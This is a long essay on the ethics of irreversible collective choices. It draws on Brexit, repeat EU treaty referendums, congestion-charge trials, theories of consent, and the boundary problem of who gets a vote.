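### Should a country wait or try?

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced a way to value keeping an option open. Suppose a government can irreversibly flood a valley to build a dam. The dam would bring a benefit of 1 at first. After that, it has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 40% chance of causing a harm of 10.

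| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 3 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Wait, learn, and build only if the news is good | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |

A planner who ignores what she will learn builds now, because building is worth 3 and waiting is worth 2. Counting what she will learn raises the value of waiting to 6, so she waits. The difference of 4 between the last two rows is the "quasi-option value" of keeping the valley. It doesn't always justify waiting. If the dam's early benefit were 5 instead of 1, building now would be worth 7 and would be the better choice, even though it is irreversible.

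This argument for delay assumes that information arrives while the country waits. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes this from cases where people learn only by going ahead. Biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it, which supports a moratorium (a temporary ban). An oil company may have to drill to find out whether the seabed holds oil, which supports a pilot (a small-scale trial). The pilot's minimum size depends on how much the company must drill before it learns anything.

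A transformative choice usually raises some questions that people can answer while they delay it and others that delay alone won't answer. Engineers can study a reactor's cooling system during a moratorium. But postponing a new constitution won't show citizens what life under it is like, unless a similar country adopts one first. A pilot might show them, but perhaps only if it is almost as large as the change itself.

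### Temporary laws and small pilots

Lawmakers can try out a policy on a whole country by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. In 1965 the British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder for five years, and in December 1969 it made abolition permanent. From 1968 Britain kept its clocks an hour ahead through the winter, and in 1970 MPs ended that experiment by 366 votes to 81. Under a sunset clause the old arrangement returns by default, so supporters have to win a second vote to keep the change, and opponents don't need a majority to repeal it.

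Fernandez and Rodrik found that voters may reject a temporary reform when they would have accepted a permanent one. Suppose a worker must spend 3 on retraining to earn 1 more each year. Over ten years she gains 7, but in a two-year trial she loses 1, so she has good reason to support the permanent reform and oppose the trial. If the trial goes ahead anyway, she won't retrain, and the results will make the reform look worse than it is.

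Finland's basic income experiment had a similar weakness. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. The recipients knew the money would stop after two years, and everyone around them lived under the old system. The experiment could show how a temporary payment affected those people, but not what would happen to wages, or to attitudes toward work, if the whole country expected the payment for life.

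A moratorium avoids these distortions but can outlast its purpose. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. A national research program reported in 2012 that it had found no special risk to health or the environment, but parliament has kept extending the ban. Some supporters want it for other reasons, such as protecting the market for Swiss produce. Still, a country that pauses to learn should probably say beforehand what finding would end the pause.

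### Should Britain have voted again?

In a confirmatory vote, people decide whether to approve a decision a second time before it takes effect. Supporters of a second Brexit referendum wanted such a vote after voters could see the terms of leaving. Bellamy (2018), in *Second Thoughts on a Second Brexit Referendum*, borrows a joke from the novel *Tristram Shandy*, in which the ancient Goths debate every important matter twice, once drunk and once sober. Bellamy thinks the 2016 vote was legitimate, so the case for a second one had to rest on the value of reconsidering, not on defects in the first.

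Opponents called a second Brexit referendum a betrayal, or a way to keep asking voters until they gave the "right" answer. Weale (2019), in *A Second Brexit Referendum*, replies that no parliament can bind its successors, so Brexit is a process that can change rather than a single binding event. Weale also compares a second referendum to a parliament's second chamber, because both make change harder without an arbitrary threshold such as 60%. On this view, the government should accept the original result if voters confirmed it, and if they reversed it, even narrowly, the second vote would have served its purpose.

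The comparison is fair, but countries normally set up a second chamber before they know which bills it will block. Parliament could have promised a confirmatory vote in 2015 and didn't. Adding one after Leave had won would have given Remain a second chance that nobody had planned to give Leave. A promised vote might also have led the EU, which wanted Britain to stay, to offer worse exit terms in the hope that voters would reject them. Public support for a second vote was also low at first. Eleftheriadis (2017) cites a December 2016 poll in which only a third of voters would have welcomed a referendum on the terms.

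Choosing a question was also hard. If voters rejected the deal, they might have meant that Britain should stay, leave without a deal or go on negotiating. Justine Greening, a former Conservative minister, proposed that voters mark first and second preferences among three options, and Bellamy imagined them ranking four.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
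| 25% | Remain | Soft Leave | Hard Leave with a deal | No deal |
| 30% | Soft Leave | Remain | No deal | Hard Leave with a deal |
| 40% | Hard Leave with a deal | Remain | No deal | Soft Leave |
| 5% | No deal | Soft Leave | Hard Leave with a deal | Remain |

Hard Leave gets the most first-choice votes. If only the top two options stay in and everyone else's votes go to their second choice, soft Leave wins by 60% to 40%. But Remain beats each of the other options head-to-head, including soft Leave by 65% to 35%. Bellamy prefers this last method. It seems the fairest of the three, but whichever method Parliament picked, the losers could have blamed their defeat on how the votes were counted.

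I think the case for a second Brexit vote was strong as a way to settle the terms, which the 2016 ballot had left open, but weaker as a chance to try first. Voters in 2019 knew much more about the agreement than they had in 2016, but Britain was still in the EU, so they had not experienced life after leaving. A referendum on rejoining would be closer to a vote after a trial, although Britain might not get its old terms back.

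### Asking the Irish again

Three times, voters have rejected an EU treaty and then approved it about a year later.

| Treaty | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Maastricht (Denmark) | 50.7% no, 1992 | 56.7% yes, 1993 |
| Nice (Ireland) | 53.9% no, 2001 | 62.9% yes, 2002 |
| Lisbon (Ireland) | 53.4% no, 2008 | 67.1% yes, 2009 |

Elkink, Quinlan and Sinnott write that smaller states face pressure to vote again and produce the desired result. The concessions they get are usually marginal, because a bigger change would have to go back to the countries that had already ratified the treaty. Atikcan (2015), in *The Puzzle of Double Referendums in the European Union*, notes that this happens only to small countries. When French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, neither country held a second vote, although governments moved much of its content into the Lisbon treaty.

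These votes differ from a confirmatory vote because they followed a No, and none of these governments offered a second vote in case the first produced a Yes. Suppose a proposal has an even chance of winning each time, depending on turnout and how people feel about the government that month. With one vote, it passes half the time. The proposal passes 75% of the time if the government asks again after a No, but only 25% if it asks again after a Yes. The Danish and Irish practice therefore made change easier, whereas Weale's second chamber makes it harder.

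The best defense of a second vote is that the question had changed. Atikcan interviewed 38 campaigners and found the same approach in all three cases. The government got assurances from the EU on the issues that had worried voters, then warned that a second No would have serious consequences. The Danish assurances were substantial. Denmark could stay out of the euro and parts of EU policy on defense and justice, and later governments had to ask voters separately before giving up these exemptions. Danes voted against joining the euro in 2000 and agreed to join the common defense policy only in 2022.

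Ireland's assurances were weaker. Before the second Lisbon vote, Ireland won a promise that every country would keep its own member of the European Commission, which was a real change. Miller (2009), in *The Treaty of Lisbon after the Second Irish Referendum*, explains that the other governments agreed to put further guarantees into a later protocol. Those on tax, abortion and military neutrality mostly confirmed that the treaty didn't do what its opponents had claimed. They could still reassure someone who had voted No out of a mistaken fear, but opponents had some reason to say they were voting on the same treaty.

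The vote totals suggest that the two Irish reversals happened differently. Between the Nice referendums, Yes votes doubled from about 453,000 to 906,000, while No votes barely moved, from 529,000 to 535,000. Turnout had been only about 35% the first time, so the second result was a better measure of what the country wanted. Between the Lisbon referendums, No votes fell from 862,000 to 595,000, so many people must have changed their minds or stayed at home. By then Ireland was in a deep recession, and campaigners presented a Yes vote as the way to save jobs. Atikcan reports that the government had also closed a public forum where opponents could put their case.

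A second vote is easier to defend if the government doesn't control when it happens. Swiss citizens can force a vote on a constitutional change by collecting 100,000 signatures, so people on either side of an old decision can reopen it.

### Can voters still judge, and still go back?

Stockholm's trial of congestion charges looks like a clear success. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes enormous reductions in congestion and a rapid shift in opinion, and *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) puts later support at more than two thirds. The natural explanation is that people saw the benefits and changed their minds.

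Support for congestion pricing in Gothenburg rose after the city introduced a charge in January 2013. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) compared attitudes before and after, and found that none of the increase came from benefits being larger than people had expected. The main cause was status quo bias, a tendency to favor whatever is already in place. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) reached a similar conclusion using data from four cities. A vote after a trial may therefore measure how used to the change people have become, as well as what they have learned about it.

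Stockholm's timetable reduced this problem. The charge had been off for seven weeks when people voted, so they had recently lived both with it and without it. Regional pilots could go further by providing a comparison that a single national choice can't. If one region tries option A while a similar region tries option B, and most people in both end up preferring A, habit can't explain the second region's preference.

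Stockholm's trial also needed some authority of its own. The small Green Party had demanded the trial in return for supporting the national government, although the city's mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. The later referendum could authorize keeping the charge, but it couldn't show that voters had agreed to the trial. A short trial that the city can easily end needs less permission than a permanent change, much as Iceland's government needed less permission to hold talks than to join the EU.

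That argument fails if the trial can't really end. Gothenburg's voters had already tried the charge when 57% of them opposed it in an advisory referendum in September 2014. The city kept it, partly because the money was committed to a rail tunnel and other transport projects.

If going back is hard enough, the effect can be the same even when the second vote is binding. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 voters lost 1 each from a change they had all supported. If everyone would lose 2 in the switch back, none of the 80 has a reason to vote for repeal, and the change survives although most people wish it had never happened. To keep the second vote meaningful, a government has to keep the old arrangement in working order during the trial. A city can return its roads to the old arrangement by switching off the cameras. But if a country closes its mines for a trial period, the miners may have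 moved away by the time it votes on reopening them.

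## Do the people who were outvoted consent?

Somebody usually loses a vote, however often a country holds one and however large a majority it requires. In 2016, 16.1 million people voted for Britain to stay in the EU and then had to live with its departure. If they consented to this, they can't complain that the majority did it without their permission. Several philosophers have argued that outvoted people do consent to the result.

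### Agreeing to be outvoted

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the claim that people are naturally free, so nobody can come under a government without agreeing to it. Locke thinks that people who agree to form a community also agree to let its majority decide. A community is a single body that can move only one way, so it has to go where "the greater force" carries it. Illness, business and differences of opinion would soon break the community up if every decision needed everyone's consent.

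The point about unanimity is sound, but it doesn't show that the threshold must be a simple majority, since a community could also function with a 60% rule. Locke allows that the members may have expressly agreed to require more than a simple majority.

A bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone joins a country. Locke argues that parents can't bind their children, who are free to choose a government when they grow up. He says that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws, but that becoming a member of its society takes an express promise. A lodger must obey the law while she stays, but she hasn't made the agreement that gives the majority its power over members. Most people born in a country haven't either. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* (Klosko, 1991) names naturalized citizens as the main exception,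 and perhaps officials and soldiers who have sworn an oath. On this theory, an immigrant who became British in 2015 might have consented to the result of the Brexit vote while her British-born neighbor had not.

Even full members give the majority only the power it needs for the purposes they united for, which Locke describes as comfort, safety and secure property. Someone who joins a hiking club agrees to let the majority choose the route, but it is much less clear that she agrees to let it sell the equipment and open a restaurant. A transformative choice may be more like opening the restaurant, because it can change what the society is for.

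### Were the losers just mistaken?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that only the founding agreement needs to be unanimous. In Standard Ebooks' *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he argues that a citizen consents to every law, including those she voted against. On his view, the assembly asks her whether a proposal fits the general will, meaning what the citizens will as members of a community that aims at the common good, rather than whether she likes it. If she is outvoted, she was mistaken about the general will, which is also her own, and winning would have given her the opposite of what she wanted.

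The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff illustrates Rousseau's reasoning in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). A passenger for Boston mishears the conductor and runs for the Philadelphia train. If the conductor stops him and puts him on the Boston train, the passenger gets what he wants, though not what he was trying to do. Outvoted citizens would be in the same position if the majority always knew where the common good lay, but Wolff sees no reason to believe that it does. He thinks Rousseau confused an assembly that aims at the common good with one that achieves it, and may also have slipped into treating each vote as a prediction of which side will win, which the majority can't get wrong.

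The jury theorem can help Rousseau only when the question put to a vote has a right answer. Under the theorem's conditions, a large majority is almost always right, so someone who loses a vote on whether a reactor is safe may have some reason to think again. But if most people would come to approve of whichever option won, there was no right answer, and the majority cannot correct the losers as the conductor, who knows which train goes to Boston, can correct the passenger.

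Wolff thinks people who obey a law they voted against are no longer autonomous, even if they obey willingly. He makes an exception for ignorance. Someone lost in a forest, with no idea which path is best, can pick one at random without giving up any autonomy, because she has already used all the information she has. If nobody can tell which option is better, perhaps citizens also give up no autonomy by letting a vote decide. But Wolff denies that this exception covers disagreement, and a transformative choice usually involves both ignorance and disagreement. A Norwegian fisherman in 1994 couldn't foresee life inside the EU, but he may have been quite sure that he wanted Norway to control its own fishing grounds.

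Only unanimous direct democracy meets Wolff's standard, which seems too demanding. If 99 of 100 people want a change, requiring unanimity leaves those 99 under an arrangement they reject and may never have agreed to.

### What taking part commits you to

In *Democracy and disobedience*, Peter Singer (1973) asks why it is harder to justify breaking the law in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Part of his answer is that a person who takes part in a fair vote leads others to expect that she will accept the result, and they rely on it. If your friends take turns buying drinks and you keep accepting them, they can reasonably expect you to buy a round, even though you never promised to. Singer calls this "quasi-consent", and it doesn't require a founding agreement or a majority that is always right.

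It also falls short of consent as A. John Simmons defines it. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes his definition of consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. Consent has to be a deliberate act that people understand as changing their rights. Silence can sometimes be enough. If a chairman moves next week's board meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, members who say nothing have agreed, but only because they knew what he was asking, had time and an easy way to object, and wouldn't have suffered badly for doing so.

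According to IAPSS's *Tacit consent, individual will and political obligation*, the last two conditions, that objecting be easy and not have terrible consequences, are especially important to Simmons's denial that staying in a country is consent to its government. A referendum ballot seems to fail as consent for a similar reason, because a voter can choose between the options but can't refuse to be bound by the result. Aaron Ross Powell, writing for Libertarianism.org, asks what would count as refusing if voting and not voting both count as consent. Like someone who hands a mugger her wallet, a voter may only be trying to get the least bad outcome.

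Singer can accept all this, because his argument needs only reasonable reliance. In 2016 the government told every household that it would implement the result. A Remain voter who would have insisted that a Remain victory be honoured gave Leave voters some reason to expect her to accept a Leave victory. But they could rely on her to accept only what was on the ballot, which didn't mention the single market. Remain voters also couldn't rely on their opponents to stop campaigning after a narrow defeat, since Nigel Farage had made clear that he wouldn't treat one as final, so they had no duty to stop either. Campaigning to reverse a decision is different from refusing to obey the laws that carry it out.

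Someone who boycotts the vote, or announces beforehand that she won't accept the result, gives nobody a reason to rely on her. Singer's second argument for binding her is that a vote in which everyone has an equal say is a fair compromise between people who disagree. Singer's later book *Practical Ethics* adds that a country that abandons majority rule is likely to end up ruled by whoever commands the most force. That is a strong reason to keep majority rule in general, but it doesn't show that a majority may decide every question, because a country can bar the majority from deciding some matters and still be a democracy.

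### When there is no next time

Losing a vote is easier to accept when it is one of many. Someone with an even chance of winning each of ten independent votes has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing them all. If a single vote settles the matter for good, she has a 1 in 2 chance of never getting her way.

Victories on other questions may not make up for losing an irreversible vote. Suppose a voter values winning each of nine ordinary votes at 1 and winning one irreversible vote at 50. If she loses the irreversible vote and wins all the others, she has gained 9 and lost 50. A party that loses a general election can hope to govern within five years, so it has a selfish reason to accept defeat as well as a moral one. The losing side in an irreversible referendum lacks that selfish reason because it cannot reverse the result later. It may still have other reasons to comply, since the winners' votes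 count as much as its own and resistance could do a lot of harm.

Irreversibility also weakens arguments that people consent by staying in a country, because it may leave them with nowhere better to go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, Socrates thought his long residence in Athens committed him to obey its laws. Locke says that people who have consented only tacitly may sell their land and join another country, or start a new one on unoccupied land. Rousseau says residence amounts to consent, but in a footnote he limits this to free states, because elsewhere family, property or the lack of a refuge may keep people where they are.

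A referendum can itself make it harder for outvoted people to leave. In 2016, a Briton who disliked her country's direction had the right to live and work in 27 other EU countries. Brexit ended that right everywhere except Ireland, so staying in Britain afterwards is weaker evidence that she agreed to the result. If every country made the same change at once, staying would be no evidence at all.

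### Binding people who never agreed

Thomas Christiano bases the duty to comply with a vote on equality rather than consent. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people disagree about how to organize their shared life, and that everyone's judgment is biased toward their own interests and experience. People therefore need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals, and a vote in which each person counts once lets them see it. A dissenter who ignores the result puts her own judgment above everyone else's. Christiano concludes that she has a duty to comply even if she never agreed to the procedure and the majority is wrong.

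Irreversible decisions weaken this argument less than they weaken Singer's appeal to compromise, because the losers are treated as equals in the vote itself and don't have to wait for a turn to win. The argument is weaker when the same people keep losing, and Christiano accepts that a majority has less authority over a minority that always loses. A group with a 10% chance of winning each vote has a 35% chance of losing ten in a row. *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* notes signs that repeated defeats also make people see a system as less legitimate, although researchers don't yet know when or why.

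Equal votes are also less obviously fair when people have very different amounts at stake, as miners and pensioners do in a vote on closing coal mines. An irreversible choice that left people with votes but no real influence would destroy the equality that gave the choice its authority.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that people can be bound as if they had consented even when they haven't. In his example, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help people wounded in a plane crash, and the passenger replies that he hasn't agreed to take orders from her. Estlund thinks this refusal is wrong and therefore has no effect, so the passenger has the same duty to follow her instructions as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this "normative consent". If it would likewise be wrong to refuse to be governed by a fair voting procedure that makes better decisions than chance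 would, people who refuse are still bound by it.

Critics reply that a refusal is usually still valid even when it is wrong. If you selfishly refuse to lend a neighbor your ladder, she still may not take it. The wounded passengers' need might also explain the man's duty without appeal to imaginary consent. Estlund has a partial answer to this second objection, because their need explains why the man should help but not why he should follow this attendant's directions.

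The example works because the need is urgent and the attendant is trained. Norwegians faced no emergency when they voted on joining the EU, and nobody can train an electorate for something no country has done before. It is hard to see why anyone would be wrong to refuse to let a majority make that sort of choice for them. Estlund's argument is much stronger if doing nothing would also cause permanent harm. If a town must either build a dyke or move before the next flood, everyone in it has good reason to accept a common decision.

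In *Two Conceptions of Democracy and Referenda*, first published in the New Statesman, the philosopher Philip Pettit suggests testing a decision by asking whether people who dislike it can see it as tough luck, the result of a fair process in which they figured as equals, or whether they have reason to see "an alien will that stacks things against them". The test depends on what the losers have reason to think, not on how they feel.

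Pettit believes that elections alone can't pass this test. Courts and other independent bodies must also keep the government in check, and citizens need ways to challenge it between elections. He thinks the Brexit referendum failed the test because it upset the plans of people who had counted on EU membership, it may have reflected a temporary worry about immigration, and its winners treated the result as beyond challenge. Before a radical change, he would look for safeguards such as a citizens' assembly, a second vote or a higher threshold.

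His verdict on Brexit is a little one-sided. Citizens did have ways to challenge the government. The investment manager Gina Miller, for example, took it to court and won. Leave voters could also have applied the same test to membership. Britain joined the European Community in 1973 without a referendum, confirmed its membership by simple majority in a 1975 referendum, and didn't ask voters again for 41 years, while the organization changed enormously.

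Still, Pettit's test shows that the losers of an irreversible vote have limited means of contesting it afterwards. Courts and protests can affect how a government carries out the decision, but they can't bring back what it has ended. The losers can therefore call their loss bad luck only if the process was fair before the vote, when they could still change the outcome.

### What no majority may do

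Some decisions are beyond any majority's authority, whatever the procedure. Christiano holds that a majority has no authority to take away a minority's vote or its basic liberties, because doing so would deny the equality that gives the majority its authority. Courts sometimes enforce such limits. In April 1990 the men of the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted again to keep women out of cantonal votes, and that November the Federal Supreme Court overruled them. In 2009, however, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional ban on new minarets, and the ban remains in force.

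In a transformative choice, the most important rights may be those that let dissenters keep living by values the majority no longer holds. These include freedom of speech, religion and association, as well as the right to vote and the right to leave. A country should probably decide on these protections before the choice, since living with the result may change which rights people think are basic.

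A government can also protect plans that people made under the old arrangement. The Brexit withdrawal agreement let EU citizens already living in Britain, and Britons already living in the EU, stay where they were. These protections meet part of Pettit's complaint, but they did nothing for a British teenager who had hoped to work in Berlin. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that Britons had lost their EU citizenship, regardless of how they had voted.

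Basic rights don't cover most of what a transformative choice can take away. A government that closes coal mines doesn't violate anyone's freedom of speech or religion, although it may end a town's way of life. But if every way of life were a basic right, almost any group could block almost any change. Compensation and retraining are more realistic protections for the miners, even if money can't replace everything they lose.

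### Do the losers accept defeat?

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as binding "losers' consent". Researchers measure it with surveys, and it is an attitude rather than an act of consent.

In an experiment in Norway, Arnesen and three colleagues (2019) asked people about a hypothetical referendum on EU membership, varying the turnout, the margin and the winning side. The share who thought the government should follow the result ranged from a quarter to nearly everyone, depending on the combination. People who disliked the outcome were much less willing to see it carried out at any turnout or margin, and it took a larger majority to persuade them.

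The same team found a similar pattern in seven European countries (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond the Ballot*). A related paper, *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, surveyed 17,956 people in six countries and found that people accept an unwanted status quo more readily than an unwanted change. People may feel this way because changes are harder to undo, or just because they prefer what they know.

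*Winner-loser effects in contentious constitutional referenda* (van der Eijk and Rose, 2020) compared how fair each side thought the Brexit referendum was, on a scale from 1 (fair) to 5 (unfair). It studied 13,115 people whom the British Election Study interviewed before and after the vote.

| | Leave voters | Remain voters |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the vote | 3.54 | 2.72 |
| Just after the vote | 2.78 | 3.64 |

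The two sides almost exactly swapped places. Their opinions moved apart by a total of about 1.7 points, and ten months after the vote the figure had grown to 2.4. For the 2017 general election it was only 0.6. This fits the idea that defeat is harder to accept when the losers don't expect another chance to win. But a referendum also has only two options, unlike an election, so losers have no second choice to console them.

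Since both sides had voted in the same referendum, most of the swap must reflect who won. A petition for a second referendum illustrates the same effect. A Leave supporter started it a month before the vote, when he expected to lose. It called for another vote unless the winner had at least 60% on a turnout of at least 75%, and more than 4.1 million people signed it. The later growth in the gap is harder to interpret because, as van der Eijk and Rose note, reports of campaign overspending and other improprieties were gradually coming out.

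Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan surveyed 1,514 people in the first days of July 2016 and divided Remain voters into "graceful" losers, who thought the government should accept the result, and "sore" losers, who wanted a second referendum. Of the graceful losers, 57% were satisfied with democracy, compared with 37% of the sore losers and 52% of the winners. Since 45% of all losers were satisfied, about 40% of losers must have been graceful (0.4 × 57 + 0.6 × 37 = 45).

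Graceful losers knew more about the EU, which Nadeau and colleagues take as a sign that they judged the result by democratic principles. But they were also less attached to the EU, were less upset about leaving and had made up their minds later. Some of them may have accepted defeat mainly because the result mattered less to them. Mood can also affect acceptance. In another experiment, Remain voters who had just described something that made them angry were 11 percentage points more likely to call the referendum unfair than those who had described something that made them happy.

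Acceptance like this helps in practice because a government can carry out a decision more easily if its opponents comply without being forced. But people can accept a result because they are tired of arguing, don't care much or have got used to it. Arnesen suggests that some conform to a large majority. Wolff points out that a benevolent autocracy might also leave its subjects content, and their contentment wouldn't show that they had given it permission to rule.

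Consent changes what someone else has a right to do, so it has to come before the act and doesn't depend on how the person giving it feels later. If a homeowner comes back to find that a builder has removed a wall, and decides she likes the extra light, she still never gave him permission. Likewise, Remain voters who accepted the result in July 2016 had not consented to leaving, and those who signed the petition kept whatever duty they already had to obey the law.

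## Can an electorate decide for people who have no vote?

People who voted Remain in 2016 at least took part in the decision. A French nurse who had worked in London for twenty years could not vote, and neither could a 17-year-old in Leeds or anyone born since. It is hard to argue that these people must accept the result because the vote treated them as equals.

Leave won the 2016 Brexit referendum by about 1.27 million votes, and people who were not allowed to vote might have changed the result. If 60% of Britain's 1.5 million 16- and 17-year-olds had voted and split 75–25 for Remain, Leave's lead would have shrunk by 450,000. If 60% of some 2.3 million adults from other EU countries had also voted and split 90–10 for Remain, the lead would have shrunk by another 1.1 million and Remain would have won.

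The referendum could not settle which of these electorates was the right one. Before a group can vote on anything, someone has to decide who belongs to it. Deciding that by a vote requires first deciding who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. It arose in Appenzell Innerrhoden, where only men could vote on whether to give women the vote.

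Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue that this regress can be solved. One way to stop it is to accept that some people have a claim to a vote whatever any electorate thinks, as the Swiss court did for the women of Appenzell, but that requires a principle for identifying those people.

### Affected, subjected or already a citizen

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini names two leading answers to the question of who should have a vote. The all-affected principle gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone subject to it. A more traditional answer leaves the vote with existing citizens, often on the grounds that they share a nation or a culture.

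The political philosopher Robert Goodin worked out an ambitious version of the all-affected principle in 2007. A rule that gives the vote only to people whom the result will actually affect is unworkable, because nobody knows who they are until the votes are counted. Czechoslovaks living near the Austrian border had something to fear from the Zwentendorf nuclear plant only if it operated, so under such a rule their right to vote in Austria's 1978 referendum would have depended on the outcome. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that in an ideal world everyone would then vote on everything.

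Goodin thinks the extra voters would do no harm, because if people vote on their interests and have none at stake, they will vote at random and cancel out. But they would not cancel out exactly. When *n* people vote at random between two options, the typical gap is about √*n* votes, so four billion random voters would produce a gap of about 63,000, twice the margin in Austria's referendum. They also might not vote at random if they had opinions about how Austrians should live.

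More basically, having a stake in a decision doesn't always entitle someone to help make it. David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand fair consideration, but not a vote. The all-affected principle would also have let the rest of the Soviet Union, with nearly 290 million people, outvote 1.5 million Estonians on whether Estonia should become independent. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one but can't be used to draw boundaries, which is what theorists wanted it for.

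A government that can force you to obey its laws could dominate you, and a vote gives you some protection. The all-subjected principle therefore gives a vote to everyone subject to a law. It looks more manageable, but it is hard to say who is subject to a law. Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius, in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), note that American law forbids anyone in the world to give material support to terrorists. On one reading, everyone in the world should have a vote on that law. On a narrower reading, only drivers are subject to a law requiring drivers to wear seat belts, so people who never drive should have no vote on it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the principle works best as one part of the all-affected principle.

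Miller replies that a foreign law you will probably never break doesn't shape your life as your own government's laws do. That seems a good answer, but Miller's own objection is more damaging. The principle assumes a government with a fixed territory and range of powers. It can't settle whether Quebec or Canada should decide if Quebec leaves, because that vote would determine whose laws Quebecers are subject to.

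Keeping the existing electorate avoids this argument, and a democracy does need a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions. But if no democratic principle determines who belongs, there is no democratic objection to a country where one adult in a thousand can vote. Goodin thinks this is enough to refute the view.

None of these principles draws the boundary well on its own. However, Miller makes the useful practical point that a government can respond to an outsider's complaint without giving her a vote. It can instead apply the decision to a smaller area or take the matter that concerns her off the ballot.

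### Foreigners and residents

The 2016 referendum mostly used the rules for British general elections, which let Irish and Commonwealth citizens living in Britain vote. An Australian who had arrived that spring could therefore vote on EU membership, while an Italian who had arrived in 1980 could not. The rules also excluded Britons who had lived abroad for more than fifteen years. Harry Shindler, a 94-year-old war veteran living in Italy, challenged this in court and lost.

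Scotland had used a different rule for its independence referendum in September 2014. Anyone aged 16 or over who lived there could vote if they were a citizen of Britain, Ireland, another EU country or the Commonwealth. Roughly 750,000 people born in Scotland but living elsewhere in the United Kingdom could not. The Scottish rule comes close to the all-subjected principle, because it gave the vote to most people who would have lived under the new state's laws. The British rule is harder to defend on any principle. Counting everyone affected or everyone subject to British law would have let the Italian vote, and counting only citizens would have excluded the Australian.

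One defense of excluding most EU citizens living in Britain from the Brexit referendum is that few countries let foreigners vote on national questions, and that many long-term residents could have become British. The argument that they had too direct an interest in free movement to judge the question fairly is weaker, because Britons who worked in Spain or employed Polish builders had a direct interest too.

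If a government won't give people a vote, it can still protect what they have most reason to fear losing. Parliament could have guaranteed before the referendum that EU citizens already in Britain would keep their right to stay, but those citizens waited until December 2017 for even an outline agreement. People in the Republic of Ireland had no vote either and weren't subject to British law, but Brexit threatened to put a customs border across their island. Their interests were considered because Ireland had powerful allies in the EU, which made the border a priority in the negotiations. A poor country whose neighbor dams a shared river may have no such allies. A change with worldwide effects, such as the transition to advanced AI, would leave a great many people depending on the goodwill of voters elsewhere.

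### Votes at 16 and votes by age

In 2015 the House of Lords voted to let 16- and 17-year-olds take part in the EU referendum, but the Commons refused. In a transformative choice, voters of every age lack the information that matters most, which weakens the usual argument that younger teenagers know too little about politics to vote. Irreversibility adds to the case for including them, because someone slightly too young to vote on an irreversible choice never gets a say, whereas they would wait at most about five years for the next general election.

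A country could give the vote to everyone who will be an adult when the decision takes effect. For the Brexit referendum, that would have included anyone older than about fourteen and a half on polling day, although nobody knew the departure date then. It would still have left out some 11 million younger children, who will live with the result longest.

Weighting votes by age would go further. In a referendum on leaving a union, for example, each vote could count in proportion to the voter's remaining life expectancy.

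| Voters | Years left | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 older voters | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 younger voters | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Ordinary count | | 52 | 48 |
| Votes multiplied by years left | | 1,520 | 2,080 |

Leave wins the ordinary count, but Stay wins the weighted count with 58%. Axel Gosseries, writing in Bowman's volume, sees some logic in the weighting. Many countries give citizens who live abroad less voting power, partly because future laws will affect them less. An 85-year-old will also live under those laws for less time.

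Gosseries still thinks the case is far from conclusive. Women live longer than men, so the same reasoning would give them extra votes. Elderly people who already feel shut out of society might reasonably take a smaller vote as an insult. Weighting could also misrepresent the young, because if people's opinions change as they age, today's old may be a better guide to what the young will eventually want than the young are themselves. This hasn't happened with Brexit so far, since opinion as a whole has moved toward rejoining the EU. But a transformative choice may give the young values that neither age group holds now, and no weighting of today's votes would represent those values.

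### Does the earth belong to the living?

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He was the American minister in Paris, where the French were drafting a constitution. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living have a right to use the earth and enjoy what it produces without using it up. He argued that if a generation could leave its debts to the next, it could consume what the land would produce for years to come, and the land would then belong to the dead.

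Jefferson calculated how long one generation's decisions should bind. He first imagined a whole generation that comes of age at 21 on the same day and dies together 34 years later. At 21 it could take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and so on. Real generations overlap, so he then used French mortality tables to work out how long it would take for half of the adults alive at any moment to die. The answer was 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no debt, law or constitution should last longer than that unless the living renewed it. He didn't think a power of repeal was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from using it.

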